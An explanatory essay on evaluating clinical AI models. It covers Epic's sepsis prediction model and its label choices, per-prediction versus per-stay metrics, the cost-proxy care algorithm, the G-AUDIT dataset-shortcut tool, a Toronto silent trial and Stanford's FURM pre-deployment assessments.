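Epic replied that a higher threshold, which produces fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

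*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and gets an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's poor result was not an exception. Results varied a lot between hospitals, and the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

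Epic's model for unplanned readmissions came much closer to its reported performance, with a combined AUC of 0.70 compared with Epic's figure of 0.73. This may be partly because hospital records show clearly whether and when a patient came back, whereas deciding who had sepsis and when it began takes judgement.

### How a label can inflate a test result

Singh blames two choices Epic made in labelling its data. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills, and it set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

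An invented example shows how much a model's measured detection rate can vary even when its predictions stay the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors recognise and bill for 70 of them. A model flags 60 of those 70, and 5 of the 30 whom the doctors missed. It therefore finds 86% of the billed cases (60 of 70) but 65% of all cases (65 of 100). If 40 of its 65 correct alerts come after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, it gives useful warning in only 25% of all cases.

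Alerts could come late because the first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input. Such an order could raise a patient's score when the doctor already suspected an infection.

The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The university's account attributes the whole drop in AUC to this, which is too simple because the patients, hospitals and definition of sepsis also differed. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. More held-out data from Epic's original source wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those cases would have been labeled using the same definition.

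### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, many small decision trees added together, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The original version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

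To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
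| Share of all sepsis cases found | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last two rows differ in whether they include patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without a blood count, so the researchers left these patients out. That is a fair way to test the model, but the patients still had sepsis and got no reliable warning, so the last row includes them as missed cases.

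The thresholds also show why a hospital shouldn't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of the cases in the analysis, possibly far fewer.

Testing a model in live use creates another problem with labels. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, along with other criteria. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived. That is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version.

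Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem. They studied 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston while the new version ran silently, with its scores hidden from staff. They then analysed the same scores in two ways:

| | One result per hospital stay | One result per prediction |
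|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The usual method judges each hospital stay once. For patients who develop sepsis, it uses the model's highest score in the eight hours before onset. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold in hours 2, 3, 4 and 15, and sepsis begins in hour 20. The method records one correct warning and ignores the first three alerts, even though a nurse would have received them and no sepsis followed within eight hours. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner (half of them within five hours), so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them.

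Judging every prediction also has drawbacks, because the result depends on how far ahead the researchers look. Wong and colleagues also used this method and got better AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The difference may be partly because their hospitals had tuned the model, unlike the Boston hospitals. But an AUC of 0.86 doesn't measure how many alerts the model produces, so a hospital deciding how many nurses it needs to answer them should use the alert count.

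Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a period after each alert. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, because an early false alarm can suppress a correct alert later.

The Boston study also found large differences by age. Among patients over 69, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases but wrongly flagged about a third of patients without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis, but that group had only 54 cases. A hospital could set different thresholds by age, but it would first have to decide how many false alarms in older patients it would accept to catch one more case.

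By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. The new version performed better than the original at all four sites Wong and colleagues studied, so there seems to be no good medical reason to keep the original. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

### A model that predicted the wrong thing

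Using billing codes as a rough substitute for sepsis made a model look better than it was. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a commercial algorithm whose target was further from what its users wanted. US health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, but it predicted patients' costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more.

Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

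An audit toolkit could easily have passed this model. Take an invented model that predicts cost perfectly and selects everyone who will cost more than $15,000:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 80 | 80 |
| High-cost patients missed | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Patients who need extra care | 100 | 200 |
| Patients who need extra care but are missed | 20 (20%) | 120 (60%) |

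The impact ratio is 1. The false positive and false negative rates, measured against cost, are zero in both groups. A search for weak slices finds none, because there are no errors to group. Feature attribution might show that past spending and diagnoses drive the predictions, as expected of a model of future spending. A robustness test could show that small errors in the records hardly change the predictions.

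The check that exposed the online lender's mispricing, comparing predicted with actual outcomes by race, would also miss the problem here. It worked for the lender because default was the outcome the lender cared about. The hospitals' model predicted costs, and even if it did so correctly for every patient, the hospitals could still give help to the wrong people.

Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault by comparing how ill patients with similar scores were, an outcome the model wasn't trained to predict. In the table, 2% of the white patients the model passes over need extra care (20 of 920), compared with 13% of the Black patients it passes over (120 of 920). The comparison takes only a few lines of code, and most toolkits could chart it if somebody added a column for health. But somebody has to suspect a problem with the target first, and the person who chose it is not the most likely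 to do so.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to state who chose the model's objective, which alternatives were considered and what the target stands in for. They worry that an audit that starts after the objective is chosen can make an unequal policy look technically certified. Writing down "we use cost to represent need" would at least prompt readers to ask whether cost is a good measure of need. It wouldn't settle the matter, because the assumption sounds sensible until somebody compares costs with patients' health.

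### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Some faults are visible in the data before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for possible shortcuts that a model could learn from a dataset. The researchers work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. One of them, Mathias Unberath, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post (*New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, August 2026). If a dataset combines pictures from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic, a model can learn to associate the cancer clinic's better camera, or the rulers in its pictures, with cancer. It would then do badly on pictures from a patient's phone.

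G-AUDIT measures the utility and detectability of each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year a picture was taken. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability is how well software can infer the attribute from the picture, text or table that the model will receive. An attribute is a dangerous shortcut only if both are high, because a model can't use an attribute it can't detect, and using one unrelated to the label wouldn't improve its predictions.

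The standard way to measure how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information:

I(A; Y) = Σ P(a, y) × log₂ [P(a, y) / (P(a) × P(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of attribute a and label y. If two clinics supply equal numbers of pictures, and both have 40% cancers, the clinic reveals nothing about the label and the result is 0. If one has 60% cancers and the other 20%, the result is 0.12 bits. Knowing the label completely would be worth 0.97 bits, so this seems a weak clue, but a model that simply guessed "cancer" for one clinic and "no cancer" for the other would be right 70% of the time.

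Drenkow and colleagues ran G-AUDIT on a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing information:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original height of the picture | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original width of the picture | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
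| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes all concern how clinics took the pictures, so an audit that checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. Software could still predict a picture's original height and width after the researchers cropped and resized every picture to the same dimensions, probably because the original dimensions correlate with the camera or clinic. In an experiment with an artificial attribute of similar utility, the researchers estimated that relying on such a shortcut could lower a model's AUC by up to about 0.2.

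They got a similar result for recognising stigmatising language about patients in doctors' notes. For two of three kinds of language, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. The researchers point out that this doesn't rule out harm to particular groups, because some specialties see mostly patients of one sex or race.

G-AUDIT's results point to possible problems that need investigation. On intensive-care records, it marked ventilator use as highly detectable, but patients on ventilators are more likely to die, so a model that predicts deaths should take ventilator use into account. A utility of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour doesn't help predict the label in this collection. A model could still perform differently on dark and light skin.

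G-AUDIT can only examine attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues say that their method would have automatically found known shortcuts such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but it could have found the drains only if the hospital had recorded which patients had them. Researchers found that shortcut by looking at the images. For recorded attributes, there is good evidence for the approach. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version for medical images, reports that the method reliably identified nearly invisible planted artefacts in a test with hundreds of trained models.

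The tool also can't detect a problem that affects every case in the dataset equally. For example, if all the pictures have the same file format, the format can't help predict the label, so its utility is zero. The model may still fail on pictures in another format.

### Silent trials

Doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto wanted a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Most such swelling goes away without treatment, but children may have years of scans and painful tests before doctors can be sure. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images.

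The hospital then ran a silent trial, in which a model scores current patients but nobody acts on the scores. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions while the clinical team, who couldn't see them, treated the children as usual. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.50 and flagged every kidney.

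The researchers first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the training pictures were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. They saved the new pictures as JPEGs, and the AUC rose to 0.85:

| Test | AUC | Surgical cases found | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
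|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same pictures, saved as JPEGs | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

A doctor would probably have noticed a model that recommended surgery for everybody, so the next row is more worrying. With the format corrected, the AUC looked respectable, but the threshold chosen on the old data cleared only 32% of the children's healthy or self-healing kidneys, compared with 69% in the held-out test. A hospital that looked only at the AUC could have deployed this version and spared far fewer children the tests than it expected. Retraining with the new pictures helped, but the share stayed below 69%.

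Kwong and colleagues also checked the final model by sex, ultrasound machine and postal area. They were reassured that it found over 90% of surgical cases in every group, but the groups were small. For example, it found all six surgical cases among girls. By the formula used earlier for Explabox's templates, that result is compatible with missing up to 39% of such cases.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, lists problems besides bad predictions that a silent trial can catch: inputs that don't arrive reliably, scores that arrive too late and more alerts than staff can handle. Testing on held-out data can't reveal most of these problems, because the data are already complete. Since nobody acts on the scores during a silent trial, the model also can't influence the outcomes used to judge it, as the live sepsis alerts could.

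A silent trial can't show whether a model helps, because doctors don't see its scores. They may ignore correct alerts or trust wrong ones, and measuring this requires a trial in which they see the scores. A silent trial also can't correct a bad label. The care-management algorithm would have passed a silent trial that tested it against patients' later costs.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, found that hospitals run these trials in different ways, with no agreed standard. A team can therefore call almost any silent run of a model a silent trial, even one too short to include many cases of the disease.

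### Stanford's assessments before deployment

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, assesses whether models are fair, useful and reliable (FURM). The hospital's data science team runs each assessment in three stages, which cover whether to use a model, how to install it, and how to measure its effects. The hospital asks whether a model would be worth having if it worked, then plans a silent run followed by a live one for models it intends to use.

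In the first stage, the team defines the problem the model should solve and what staff would do with its output. The team then simulates the whole process, including how many patients staff can see, because a better model doesn't help a clinic that is already full. Suppose a model flags 20 patients a day, 5 of whom have a disease, and the clinic can examine 8 of them. On average, it finds two cases. A second model flags 28 patients, 7 of whom have the disease. It catches 40% more cases on held-out data, so a toolkit would rate it higher in recall, but the clinic can still examine only 8 patients and still finds two cases on average.

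The team also projects costs and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about possible harms. Senior leaders of the hospital and medical school review the report at a monthly meeting and recommend which projects should go forward. By 2024 the team had completed the first stage for six models, and two had gone forward:

| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Could it support itself financially? | Went forward? |
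|---|---|---|---|
| Better records and billing codes for inpatients | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Finding narrowed arteries, mostly in the legs | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from existing scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | No | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
| Identifying heart attacks in the emergency department | 150 | No | No |

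Four models didn't advance, and Callahan and colleagues give cost-related reasons for three of them. The heart attack model would have helped too few people for its price. They cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to build one model into a hospital's work, which is over $1,300 per patient if it serves 150 patients in the first year and about $6 per patient if it serves 35,000. The cancer model required full-time nurses to contact a small number of patients, though the team thought that including more types of cancer could change the result. For the sepsis model, the projected cost of missed cases was too high compared with the benefit of the cases it would catch. Callahan and colleagues don't explain the decision on the heart scan model, which would have affected more patients than the artery model and also paid for itself.

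Counting patients is a crude guide because a quick diagnosis of a heart attack is worth far more than a correct billing code. The simulation can account for this by giving each outcome a value, but the result then depends on who sets the values.

In the fairness review, Stanford's reviewers found problems that a comparison of error rates might have missed. The cancer model was trained on data from patients who came to the emergency department, so it could have steered nurses towards people who readily seek care and away from those who don't. The care-management algorithm had a similar fault, but the reviewers noticed this one before the model was used on any patients. They also warned that the billing model could increase what patients pay, and that the artery model, which its developers hoped would find missed cases among women and people who aren't white, would mostly be used on white patients.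 Both models still went forward, as the hospital's leaders were generally willing to proceed despite ethical concerns if staff could monitor them or reduce them by changing how they used the model.

Stanford was still using the assessments in January 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). In that article, its chief medical information officer said that top executives sit on the deciding committees instead of waiting for reports. The 2024 paper gives no results from patients for the two models that went forward. Comparing such results with the projections would show how far to trust the next assessment, at least for models the hospital accepts. It would be harder to learn whether the hospital was wrong to turn down the heart attack model, but a silent trial could at least count the patients the model would have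 flagged before their doctors did.
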